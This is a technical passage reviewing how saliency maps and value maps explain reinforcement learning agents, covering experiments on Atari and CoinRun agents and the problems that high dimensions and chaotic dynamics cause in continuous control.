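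The tunnel's brightness in the saliency map therefore depended partly on its position on the screen, which counts against the claim that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. But the agent could still have learned to send the ball to the place where its tunnels usually appear. The test also measured only saliency. Testing whether the agent aims at the moved tunnel would require letting it play on from the altered scene and recording where the ball goes.

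### How often researchers tested their claims

To find out whether this was an isolated case, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited one of the common saliency methods for game agents. They found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with a further experiment.

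Eight of the 46 claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, who tested none of them with a further experiment. One was that their Space Invaders agent had learned to aim. Their evidence was that an alien became bright on the actor's saliency map, then on the critic's, and then the agent shot it. Other claims could hardly be tested. For example, it is unclear what observation would count against one paper's claim that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

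The three experiments show that such tests can be easy. In one, saliency suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so the researchers placed an extra pellet next to its usual route. The agent went past without eating it. In another, the researchers turned the enemy formation in Space Invaders upside down, but the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the level. In the third, a Seaquest agent seemed not to know when to come up for air, and recordings of its games showed that it usually died of suffocation.

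Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: the object that is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the behaviour that should follow. They conclude that saliency maps are good for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them. An example from Greydanus and colleagues fits this advice. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent played badly, and the ghosts were dark on its saliency map. This led them to examine the reward function, where they found that the agent received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

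### Two tests in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues applied their own method to Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have memorised which action goes with which score and be using the score to navigate the board.

Researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it at one value, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered the reward the agent earned over time, usually because it died sooner, and some did much more harm than others. Yet the score's brightness on the saliency map followed nearly the same course as in a normal game.

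They then calculated, for each change, the correlation between the difference in reward and the difference in saliency. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for maps made by masking objects and from −0.10 to −0.02 for maps made by blurring. Gradient maps gave 0.26 to 0.29 for the random, fixed and falling scores. Several of these correlations are statistically significant because each covers about 1,000 time steps, but even a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

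The maps were partly right here, because they highlighted the score and changing the score did hurt the agent's performance. They did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would hurt performance most.

The other test checked whether enemies become brighter on the saliency map as they approach the player. They seemed to in the videos, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Atrey and colleagues measured the correlation between enemies' distance from the player and their saliency over 1,000 frames of normal play. They then moved the enemies closer or farther away and measured it again. If nearby enemies are brighter, the correlation should be negative.

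| Enemy | Masking, normal play | Masking, enemy moved | Blurring, normal play | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The −0.30 for the second enemy is probably a misprint for −0.03. The reported p-value of 0.35 fits −0.03 but would be impossible for a correlation of −0.30 over 1,000 frames.

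With blurring, all five correlations in normal play were negative, which gives some support to the impression from the videos. But the correlations were weak and largely vanished when the researchers moved the enemies. Something else probably varied with distance during normal play, such as where on the board the encounters took place.

These tests used one kind of agent in two games, and Atrey and colleagues say that their choice of agent was arbitrary. The results show that a plausible reading of a saliency map can fail when tested, but not how often such readings are wrong in general. When Beylier and colleagues compared four algorithms, they took this criticism into account by measuring saliency per object and checking the result with recoloured bricks.

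### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency map may not depend on what the network has learned at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this, using image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and made a new map after each step. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so if the map depends on that learning, it should look very different from the original.

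Maps made from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture throughout, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together. In an erratum to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo later corrected the claim that guided backpropagation does not respond to randomisation at all. Randomising the lower layers does distort its map, but randomising the higher layers, which turn detected shapes into a decision, does not.

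Integrated gradients still showed the object's outline after the researchers randomised many layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. Suppose three patches have scores of +3, −2 and +1 before randomisation and −3, +2 and +1 afterwards. A map that shows only the size of each score would look the same, although two of the patches now have the opposite effect. With a black baseline, a black background always scores zero, so the object's outline survives whatever the network computes. Many Atari games are especially prone to this because they have bright objects on a black background.

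In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise which label went with which image. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise its shape.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly similar to that output. On a game screen, an edge detector would outline the ball, the paddle and the enemies, which are the objects people expect a good agent to use. A map that looks sensible is therefore weak evidence that the method works.

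Two papers question the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) re-examined it in causal terms, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticised randomising from the top layer down. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and these may already detect objects, so we should expect some similarity between the maps. Passing the test also proves little, because a map can depend on the weights and still be misleading.

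### A dispute over guided backpropagation

Rosynski and colleagues argue that the criticism of guided backpropagation does not apply to game-playing agents. They trained two DQN-type agents and two A3C agents on Seaquest, and two of the four on Breakout as well. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and most stable maps, and it also helped them find programming errors.

Their best evidence comes from a DQN-type agent that had learned to keep its submarine at one depth and shoot at whatever appeared to its left or right. Fish at that depth were brighter on the saliency map than fish at other depths. An edge detector would have outlined all the fish equally, so the map must have reflected something the network had learned.

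But this does not refute Adebayo and colleagues, because Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye and list no test with randomised weights. After the erratum, both sets of results can be true. Guided backpropagation responds to the lower layers, so its maps can differ between a well-trained and a badly trained network, or between fish that the lower layers detect strongly and weakly. The remaining criticism is that it does not respond to the higher layers. To answer this, someone would have to randomise the higher layers of a game-playing agent and show that the map changes.

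The experiments also show little about how value-based and policy-gradient agents differ. The best agent by far was a DQN-type network with attention and memory, which scored 9,521 points in Seaquest, and most of the published results concern that agent. If its maps look clearer than those of the A3C agents, that could be due to the algorithm, the network or better training.

Rosynski and colleagues also looked for maps that explain particular actions. Grad-CAM can produce a separate map for each action, so they expected a fish to stand out when the agent was swimming away from it or about to shoot it. No method singled out the features behind an action. In one case, a DQN-type agent had never learned to surface, but the oxygen gauge was bright on the map of its value branch when the air had run out, because the network had linked the gauge to the end of the game.

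The maps were more useful for monitoring training. A variant of Grad-CAM that discards negative gradients showed recognisable objects after 325 games, when 75% of the agent's actions had been random. The agent's rewards did not show that it was learning until about game 1,500.

### A benchmark of perturbation methods

Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on DQN agents in four Atari games, comparing five saliency methods on 1,000 frames from each game. Three were Greydanus and colleagues' blur, SARFA, and occlusion, which covers one square patch at a time. The fourth, RISE, covers random parts of the frame many times and averages the results. The fifth, LIME, divides the frame into segments, removes different combinations of them and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

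Most of the maps changed considerably when Huber and colleagues randomised the network, but those from the blur method stayed fairly similar after they randomised the output layer. To find the cause, they changed one part of the method at a time. Covering spots in black instead of blurring them made little difference. But replacing the squared difference across all actions with the change in the chosen action's value made the maps depend far more strongly on the learned weights.

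A short calculation suggests why. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer and W the weights of the output layer, so that the outputs change by WΔh. If the entries of W are independent random numbers with an average of zero and a variance of σ², and there are n actions, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\sigma^2\lVert \Delta h\rVert^2$$

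The score then measures how much the blur changes the hidden layer, whether or not the change favours any action. If blurring a patch changes the hidden layer strongly, the patch will usually be bright with either learned or random output weights. A single action's output, by contrast, can rise or fall, and random weights make the direction arbitrary. The calculation is the same for logits and Q-values, so maps of policy networks made with the original formula should have the same weakness.

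To test whether the highlighted pixels influence the agent, Huber and colleagues started with a completely covered frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the pixels brightest in the saliency map. After each step they recorded either the Q-value or the advantage of the agent's original action. If the brightest pixels are the ones that influence the agent, this number should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They ran the test with frames covered in black and in random noise. The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man. The ranges for LIME cover three ways of dividing the frame.

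| Method | Q, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q, noise cover | Advantage, noise cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.46 to 0.67 | −0.44 to −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

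When parts of the image were covered in black, occlusion found the pixels that matter for the Q-value, and SARFA found those that matter for the advantage. This was expected, since SARFA ignores changes that affect all actions equally. None of the inspected SARFA maps highlighted the game's score, while the other methods' maps often did. The score helps a lot in estimating a state's value, but usually little in choosing an action.

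With a noise cover, most methods did no better than a random map, and some did worse, because of how the researchers had made the maps. For occlusion and SARFA, they had covered patches in black, so the maps showed where black patches affect the agent. When Huber and colleagues used grey patches for occlusion instead, its score for Q with a noise cover rose to 2.98, but its scores with a black cover fell to about the level of a random map. The results for blurring also depended on the type of cover, although blurring is supposed to avoid this dependence on colour.

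The rankings also differed between games. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures. Scores varied from frame to frame, often by as much as the average, so a method that is better on average may be worse on a given frame.

All these measurements check a map against the network's own response to altered frames, because nobody knows the agent's true reasons. Maier and colleagues are trying to provide a test where the correct answer is known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that researchers can calculate gradients through it, from a pixel on the screen back to the memory and the joystick. Their two versions reproduce all 64 supported games exactly. Because the console's workings are fully known, researchers can check the explanation a saliency method gives for how the console produces a pixel. This would test the methods on a complex system, but it would not make the agent's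 network any easier to verify.

### Object detectors in CoinRun

The strongest positive case involves a policy-gradient agent that researchers trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps on CoinRun. In this game, the player has to avoid enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level, and each run generates a new level. The only reward is for the coin, so the critic's output is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for delay. The agent, which has no memory, failed only about one level in 200.

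The researchers applied integrated gradients to the third of five convolutional layers and calculated how much each activation raised or lowered the critic's estimate. They combined the layer's 32 channels into a few groups that tended to contribute together. To find out what each group responded to, they looked up the game images that activated it most. One group responded to buzzsaws, another to coins, another to enemies moving left, and another to both the agent itself and enemies moving right. The coins mostly raised the estimate, and the dangers mostly lowered it.

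The maps also helped explain some of the critic's mistakes. At one point its estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. At another point it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network responded to the crouching agent as if it were a buzzsaw.

So far, this is the kind of reading that Atrey and colleagues criticised. But the researchers went on to test it by making the agent blind to one kind of object. If v is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to buzzsaws, and a is the activity at some position, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

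$$a' = a - \frac{v\cdot a}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

This removes only the part of the activity along v. If the reading is right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws more often and otherwise play as before. The researchers tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
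| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent fail at buzzsaws about 34 times as often and had no measurable effect on its other abilities. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also led to more collisions with right-moving enemies, but enemies can turn around, so some of them may have been moving left when the agent made its mistake.

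In the last row, where the buzzsaws were invisible, they caused the agent to fail in 32.20% of levels. The edit produced only about 39% of that increase in failures, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the map did not show. Repeating the edit raised that share to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered.

The test also showed that the buzzsaw feature affects the agent's actions as well as its value estimates, since the actor and critic share the edited layer and the edit changed how the agent played. The saliency maps, which explained the critic, could not have established this on their own.

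A coin detector, however, does not prove that the agent is trying to get the coin. In the usual version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so the coin and the end of the level predict success equally well. A coin that raises the critic's estimate is therefore consistent with an agent that wants the coin or one that wants to reach the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment in which researchers moved the coin to the middle of the level. The agent typically ignored it and ran on to the end. Agents trained with the coin at random positions in the last 20% of the level also learned to collect it elsewhere.

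### More training levels, clearer features

The researchers who edited the CoinRun agent suspected that its features were easy to recognise because its training levels varied so much. To test this, they trained new agents on between 100 and 100,000 fixed levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers, who weren't told how many levels each agent had seen, judged whether eight of its features responded consistently to the same objects and affected the value estimate in a way that made sense. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the feature judgements are also averaged over the two researchers.

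| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so their training results didn't reveal these differences. An agent trained on 100 levels can memorise them. The 100-level agent's value estimate rose smoothly during a level, as if based on the number of steps left, and its features responded to irrelevant objects in the background. With 100,000 levels, memorising is much harder, and detecting buzzsaws and enemies works on every level.

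This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, that features become interpretable if and only if the training situations vary enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the clear features were object detectors, all in a single layer. Its graphics and basic rules hardly vary, and the layers before and after that one were much harder to interpret.

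The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven, and the experiment has clear weaknesses. The judgements were subjective, and the four ratings for the agents trained on 100 levels ranged from 3.75% to 52.5%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value estimate rose, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have biased the result. The experiment also covers only one game and one algorithm.

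Even for the well-trained agent, the maps were sometimes hard to read. Neighbouring parts of the same buzzsaw sometimes had opposite effects on the value estimate. The researchers think this happens when two features usually appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If reaching the end should raise the estimate by 2 percentage points, the network could add 1 point for each of them, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The estimate would be nearly the same either way, but in the second case the map would show the wall lowering it.

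The agents all used PPO and differed only in the number of levels they were trained on. Their features became easier to interpret as that number increased. This complicates the claim that saliency maps become harder to use as environments become more complex, because a game with 100,000 levels has far more states than one with 100. More variety can therefore make an agent's saliency maps easier to read, while making the environment harder to cover with state-value maps, since each level would need its own map.

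It might also help explain the trouble with Atari. Breakout and Amidar always present the same layout and respond identically to the same moves, so an agent can do well by memorising positions, as a CoinRun agent can when trained on only 100 levels. If a tunnel nearly always appears in the same place, the agent doesn't need to learn to recognise tunnels elsewhere. One could test this by training Breakout agents on walls with gaps in random places and then repeating the experiment with the shifted bricks.

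## Continuous control: many dimensions and irregular value functions

Atari agents choose from a handful of actions and receive screen images that people can also view. In continuous control, the agent sets quantities such as the torque at each joint of a simulated robot, and it often receives a list of angles and speeds instead of an image. This creates two separate problems for state-value maps: the state has too many dimensions to draw, and values can differ sharply between nearly identical states. Saliency maps still take little compute, but their values are harder to compare with one another.

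### Counting the points

A pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, so a map with 50 points per axis needs 50² = 2,500 values. An agent in Walker2d, the task with a two-legged walking figure, observes 17 numbers. At the same resolution, its map needs

$$50^{17} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{28}$$

values. A computer that evaluated a critic a billion times per second would take about 2.4 trillion years to fill it in, and the result would still have 17 axes.

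Some dimensions can be left out of a map without loss. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) lists 18 numbers for a similar walker: the torso's horizontal position, height and angle, six joint angles, and the speed of each of these nine. On flat ground, the value doesn't depend on how far along the track the walker is, so a map can omit the horizontal position. But this only divides the number of points by 50.

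The number of points needed depends on the robot, not on how the agent learned, so a value-based agent controlling the same body would need just as many.

### Slices, projections and trajectories

The usual substitute is a slice, which varies two of the numbers and keeps the others at their values from one chosen moment. A slice for Walker2d takes 2,500 evaluations of the critic, as many as for the pendulum. However, Walker2d's 17 numbers form 136 pairs, and each slice holds only for the chosen values of the other 15. A slice over the two knee angles could look quite different if the torso leaned further forward.

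Slices also pass through states that cannot occur. In the standard pendulum task, which Deshpande (2020) uses as an example in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, the agent observes the sine and cosine of the pendulum's angle and its angular velocity. A slice that varies the sine and cosine independently covers a square, but only the points on the unit circle inside it correspond to an angle. The point (0.5, 0.5), for example, is impossible because sin² + cos² would equal 0.5 instead of 1. In Walker2d, bending a knee while the torso height stays fixed may put a foot through the floor.

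The critic still outputs a number for these points. It was trained on states the policy visited, and elsewhere its output depends on how the network extrapolates. A smooth hill in such a region may therefore be unrelated to returns. The same applies to postures that are possible but never occur in the agent's gait. Even on states close to those it was trained on, a Walker2d critic can be badly wrong, as the 50% error in the 2018 tests showed.

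Researchers can avoid some of these problems. For the pendulum, they can vary the angle and calculate the sine and cosine from it. For a walker, they can use the simulator to reject postures that overlap the floor, and leave blank any point that lies far from every recorded state. If a posture is possible but the agent never adopts it, the critic can only extrapolate its value. Rollouts from that posture can estimate the value from actual returns, but they take much more computation.

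Deshpande's tool, Vizarel, plots each state in the agent's stored experience as a point on a plane, using PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. Like any such projection, the plot shows only states that occurred. PCA keeps the directions in which the states vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to place similar states next to each other. Larger points mark states where the critic's one-step error is larger, and hovering over a point displays the robot in that state. Colouring the points by value would give something like a state-value map.

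The axes of a t-SNE plot have no physical meaning, and the distances between separate groups of points are unreliable. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used t-SNE to plot 18 numbers describing a four-legged robot's movements. The points for two new gaits, pacing and galloping, fell inside a circle formed by trotting, bounding and getting up after a fall. Yu and colleagues took this to mean that the new gaits are closely related to those three skills. The plot is weak evidence for that, because whether t-SNE places a group inside or outside such a circle may depend little on its distance from the other groups in the original 18 dimensions.

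Plotting value along a trajectory, as with the gift-opening agent, avoids both impossible states and meaningless axes. If the robot stumbles, the plot shows whether the critic's estimate fell before or after it did. One can also plot the return the agent collected from each step onward and see where it differs from the estimate.

Deshpande plots the critic's one-step error in this way for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner trained with DDPG. The error varied widely over the run, which Deshpande reads as a sign that the critic overestimates some values. It could also vary because some parts of a stride are harder to predict. Comparing the critic's estimates with actual returns would help distinguish these explanations.

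| Picture | States shown | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slice | A grid over two numbers, with the rest fixed | The other dimensions; some points may be impossible |
| Projection | Recorded states, arranged by similarity | The meaning of the axes |
| Trajectory plot | One run, in order | Everything the run did not pass through |

### When neighbouring states have very different values

Any map drawn on a grid relies on values changing little between neighbouring points. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that this condition can fail even when the environment and the policy have no randomness or sudden jumps.

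Suppose two runs under the same policy start a small distance δ apart. In a chaotic system, the distance between them grows roughly as

$$\lVert s'_t - s_t \rVert \approx \delta\, e^{\lambda t}$$

until it is as large as the system allows. The rate λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. Meanwhile the discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards as γᵗ, which equals e to the power t log γ. If λ is less than −log γ, the weights shrink faster than the runs separate. A tenfold smaller step in state then gives a tenfold smaller bound on the change in value.

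If λ is greater than −log γ, the theorem guarantees only

$$|V(s') - V(s)| \le C\, \lVert s' - s \rVert^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\log \gamma}{\lambda}$$

where C is a constant. The exponent α is now below 1, and the smaller it is, the rougher the function can be. A short argument shows where it comes from. The runs need about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps to become a distance of 1 apart. From then on, their rewards may have nothing to do with each other, and those rewards still have a weight of γᵀ. Substituting T gives exactly δ to the power α.

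With γ = 0.99, −log γ is about 0.01, so any rate above 0.01 per step is enough. At λ = 0.1, α is also about 0.1. Two runs that start a millionth apart take 138 steps to separate, when rewards still have 25% of their full weight. Starting them ten times closer delays the separation to step 161, when the weight is 20%, so the bound on the change in value shrinks only about 1.26-fold. Shrinking it tenfold would require starting states about nine billion times closer together. Making the grid finer is therefore not a practical way to get an accurate map.

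Wang, Herbert and Gao illustrate this with a problem in one dimension. The state is a position between −1 and 1. At each step, the policy multiplies the position by a number greater than 1, and the environment cuts off anything beyond the ends. The cost per step is the distance from zero. An agent that starts at exactly zero stays there and pays nothing. From any other position it moves outwards to an end and remains there, paying 1 per step. If the multiplier is 2 and γ is 0.99, the total discounted costs are:

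| Starting position | Steps to reach the end | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 0 |
| 0.000000001 | 30 | 74.8 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 82.7 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 91.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

A map would show one pale point with everything around it dark. If the grid did not include zero, the map would show almost no variation.

This system is not chaotic, and its only extreme point is the unstable balance at zero. In other problems, the value function is irregular everywhere. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs a problem where the state is again a single number and, for each action, the next state is a function of the current one made up of at most three straight lines. The optimal value function is a fractal with no slope at any point. Because these are optimal values, value-based agents face the same difficulty.

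### How far the theorem applies

The theorem covers deterministic policies and gives a worst-case bound on how rough V can be, so V may be smoother than the bound allows. For example, if every state has the same cost, the value map is flat however chaotic the motion. Wang, Herbert and Gao expect rough values when the two runs keep incurring different costs and the discount factor is close to 1.

Their experiments tested a companion result, which gives the same exponent for how the expected return changes with the policy's weights. They drew policies at random instead of training them. For acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint, they estimated an exponent of 0.43 at γ = 0.9. For a one-legged hopper, the curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8 but jagged at 0.99. These experiments do not directly measure how rough a state-value map is. Also, an untrained robot that is falling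 over may move more chaotically than one that has learned to walk.

Young and Pugeault measured the separation rates of agents trained with three methods on seven simulated tasks, with γ = 0.99. All three methods produced positive rates in the four tasks with a walker or a cheetah. For agents trained with Dreamer V3, a method that learns a model of its environment, the average rate was 0.16 in Walker Walk and 0.03 in Cheetah Run, both above the threshold of 0.01. The walker still performed well, with an average reward of 949 out of a possible 1,000.

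They also plotted the return of a deterministic walker agent, trained with SAC, along a line through the state space. This amounts to a one-dimensional slice of the true value function. Changing the torso's initial angle by up to 0.0005 degrees made the runs diverge after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied considerably. Any plausible map of a walker's state values would space its points farther apart than that.

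The rate depends on the policy as well as the environment. In a task that only requires moving a point to a target, agents trained with SAC and TD3 had negative rates, so runs that started close together converged. Dreamer V3 agents had a slightly positive rate in the same task. Without any actions, the rate was zero in every environment. Young and Pugeault then penalised Dreamer V3 during training for variation among its predicted futures. This lowered the rate in Walker Stand from 0.17 to 0.07, while the reward fell only from 973 to 962. In Walker Walk, the rate fell only from 0.16 to 0.14. Training can therefore make a value map more regular, although both rates stayed above the threshold.

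A critic's map usually does not show this irregularity. Wang, Zhang and Gao point out that networks with the usual activation functions cannot represent a fractal. The slope of such a network is bounded, so its map looks smooth when magnified far enough, even if the true value function is not smooth.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a jagged critic may have overfitted. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks cannot distinguish real irregularity from overfitting, since nobody knows the correct value function. It therefore constructs control problems around a value function chosen in advance. Some of these functions have kinks, lines where the slope changes suddenly. Kinks are a milder irregularity than fractals and arise in ordinary control problems, such as where the best action switches from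 full throttle to full brake.

### How random actions smooth the values

Most policy-gradient agents act at random to some degree during training, and this blurs the irregularities. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse policies that draw each action from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average action value in state s is then

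$$L_s(\mu, \sigma^2) = \int Q(s,a)\,\mathcal{N}(a;\, \mu, \sigma^2)\, da$$

which is a blurred copy of Q over the actions. The same equation describes how heat spreads through a material, with σ² in the role of time. Blurring multiplies a ripple of frequency k by e to the power −k²σ²/2. With σ = 0.05, a ripple that repeats every 0.1 units of action shrinks to less than 1% of its height, while one that repeats every 1 unit keeps 95%.

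This smoothing helps explain why policy gradients work on problems where the exact gradient may not exist, but it depends on the amount of noise. When a hopper was trained to stand, standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5 gave good, stable results, but 0.005 and 5 did not. At 0.005 the landscape stayed jagged, and at 5 the blur removed the solution as well. After training with σ = 0.05, the return changed smoothly around the final policy, although it had been jagged around the initial one. A trained agent's value map may therefore be more regular than the theorem would suggest for an arbitrary policy.

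Blurring harmed training for a drone with two propellers. To stay level, the drone needs equal thrust from both, so the best policy sits on a narrow spike. Training that started from this policy lost it after one round and never recovered it. The drone's motion is not chaotic, so sharp features can have causes other than chaos.

These results concern smoothness over actions and policy weights, not over states. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, give a condition for smoothness over states. In a system with noisy transitions, let K be the largest ratio of the distance between two next-state distributions to the distance between their starting states. If γK is below 1, the distribution of returns and its average, the value, change at a limited rate from state to state. Without noise, K is the largest factor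 by which the distance between two states can grow in one step, and chaos makes the condition fail.

Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, reach a similar result without averaging. They define a state's value as its worst-case value when an adversary may shift the next state slightly. This value function has a bounded slope even if the ordinary one does not, and the bound is inversely proportional to the size of the permitted shift.

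An agent trained with noise and then run without it thus has two value maps. The critic learned the smoother one, which includes the effect of the random actions. Rollouts of the final deterministic policy give the other, where neighbouring points may have unrelated colours if the task is chaotic. Averaging rollouts from several random starts within each cell makes this map easier to read, as long as the map is labelled as showing cell averages rather than the values of exact states.

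### One saliency map per joint

Saliency maps can still be computed despite the many dimensions and chaos, but there are more outputs to explain. A typical policy outputs a mean and a spread for each motor. Walker2d has six motors, so explaining all the means takes six maps of 17 numbers each. The spreads would add six more maps, although in many PPO implementations the spread is the same in every state, so its saliency is zero.

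The probability of an action is a useful output to explain when actions are discrete, but not in continuous control, where any exact torque has probability zero. For continuous tasks, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* explains the policy's mean action instead.

Combining the maps into one loses information, and what is lost depends on the method. *STAR* (2026), a paper on controlling robots from camera images, measures how far the action extends in its own current direction and takes the gradient of that length. Suppose the action is (1, 0) and changing some pixels turns it into (1, 1). Its length in the original direction is still 1, so those pixels score zero, even though a second joint has started to move.

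Yu and colleagues add up the sizes of the scores over all the actions instead. For input i, they compute

$$G_i = \sum_j \left| \phi_{ij} \right|$$

where φᵢⱼ is the integrated-gradients score of input i for action j. This finds every input that moves some joint, but it does not show which joint moves or in which direction.

The important inputs also change within a stride. Yu and colleagues found that joint positions and body velocity alternated as the most important input during trotting and bounding. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) deals with this by dividing the gait of a HalfCheetah agent into ten phases. For each phase, it fits a simpler model to the policy and draws a table of inputs against actions. The tables are easier to read than hundreds of separate maps, but they explain the simpler models, which may leave out part of what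 the network does.

### Units and correlated inputs

The pixels of a frame all use the same brightness scale, but a robot's inputs mix angles, speeds and forces, so their gradients are not comparable. If a torque rises by 2 for each radian of a joint angle, it rises by only 0.035 for each degree. Switching from radians to degrees would make the joint look 57 times less important without changing the robot's behaviour. Multiplying each gradient by how much its input typically varies during a run removes this effect.

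Integrated gradients also cancel the units, because they multiply gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline. However, the baseline is hard to choose. Yu and colleagues use a baseline of all zeros. A velocity of zero means standing still, but a joint angle of zero is an arbitrary posture, and a zero vector has no direction, so it can't indicate which way is down.

Their robot had 64 inputs of nine kinds. Four kinds accounted for about 80% of the total score: joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity. To test the ranking, they trained new agents on these four kinds alone. The new agents reached 94.7% of the original performance in getting up, 99.1% in trotting and 93.7% in bounding. Agents with only the other five kinds reached 11.7% of the original forward speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding.

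This is a stronger test than most saliency studies include, but it shows which information is sufficient for the task, not what the original network relied on, because a newly trained network can learn to use whatever it receives. The comparison was also slightly uneven, since the agents with key inputs started their training runs from carefully chosen poses, while those with all the inputs started from random ones.

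When inputs are correlated, their saliency depends on which ones the network uses. A foot's position follows from the joint angles, for example, so a network can rely on either or on both. Yu and colleagues found that the key inputs for getting up were correlated with all the other kinds. Their ranking also left out a clock signal that indicates where the agent is in its stride. This signal accounted for 28% of the score in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any kind of sensor reading. Foot contact may have scored low partly because the clock already indicates when a foot should touch the ground.

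### Critics that take the action as an input

In continuous control, the choice of policy-gradient method affects what one can learn from the critic. PPO's critic usually receives only the state and serves mainly as a baseline. DDPG and SAC have a critic that takes both the state and the action, and it shapes the policy directly. In DDPG, the actor outputs a single action μ(s), and training follows the critic's slope:

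$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big]$$

The last factor has one number per joint, which describes how the predicted return would change if that joint pushed slightly harder. SAC samples the action and adds an entropy bonus, but its actor also learns from this slope.

The slope of a DDPG critic's value estimate with respect to each action is a kind of saliency map over the actions instead of the observation. A PPO critic that takes only the state as input has no equivalent. In a well-trained DDPG agent, the slope should be close to zero for every joint that is not at its torque limit. A large slope at a joint below its limit means that a different torque would raise the critic's estimate.

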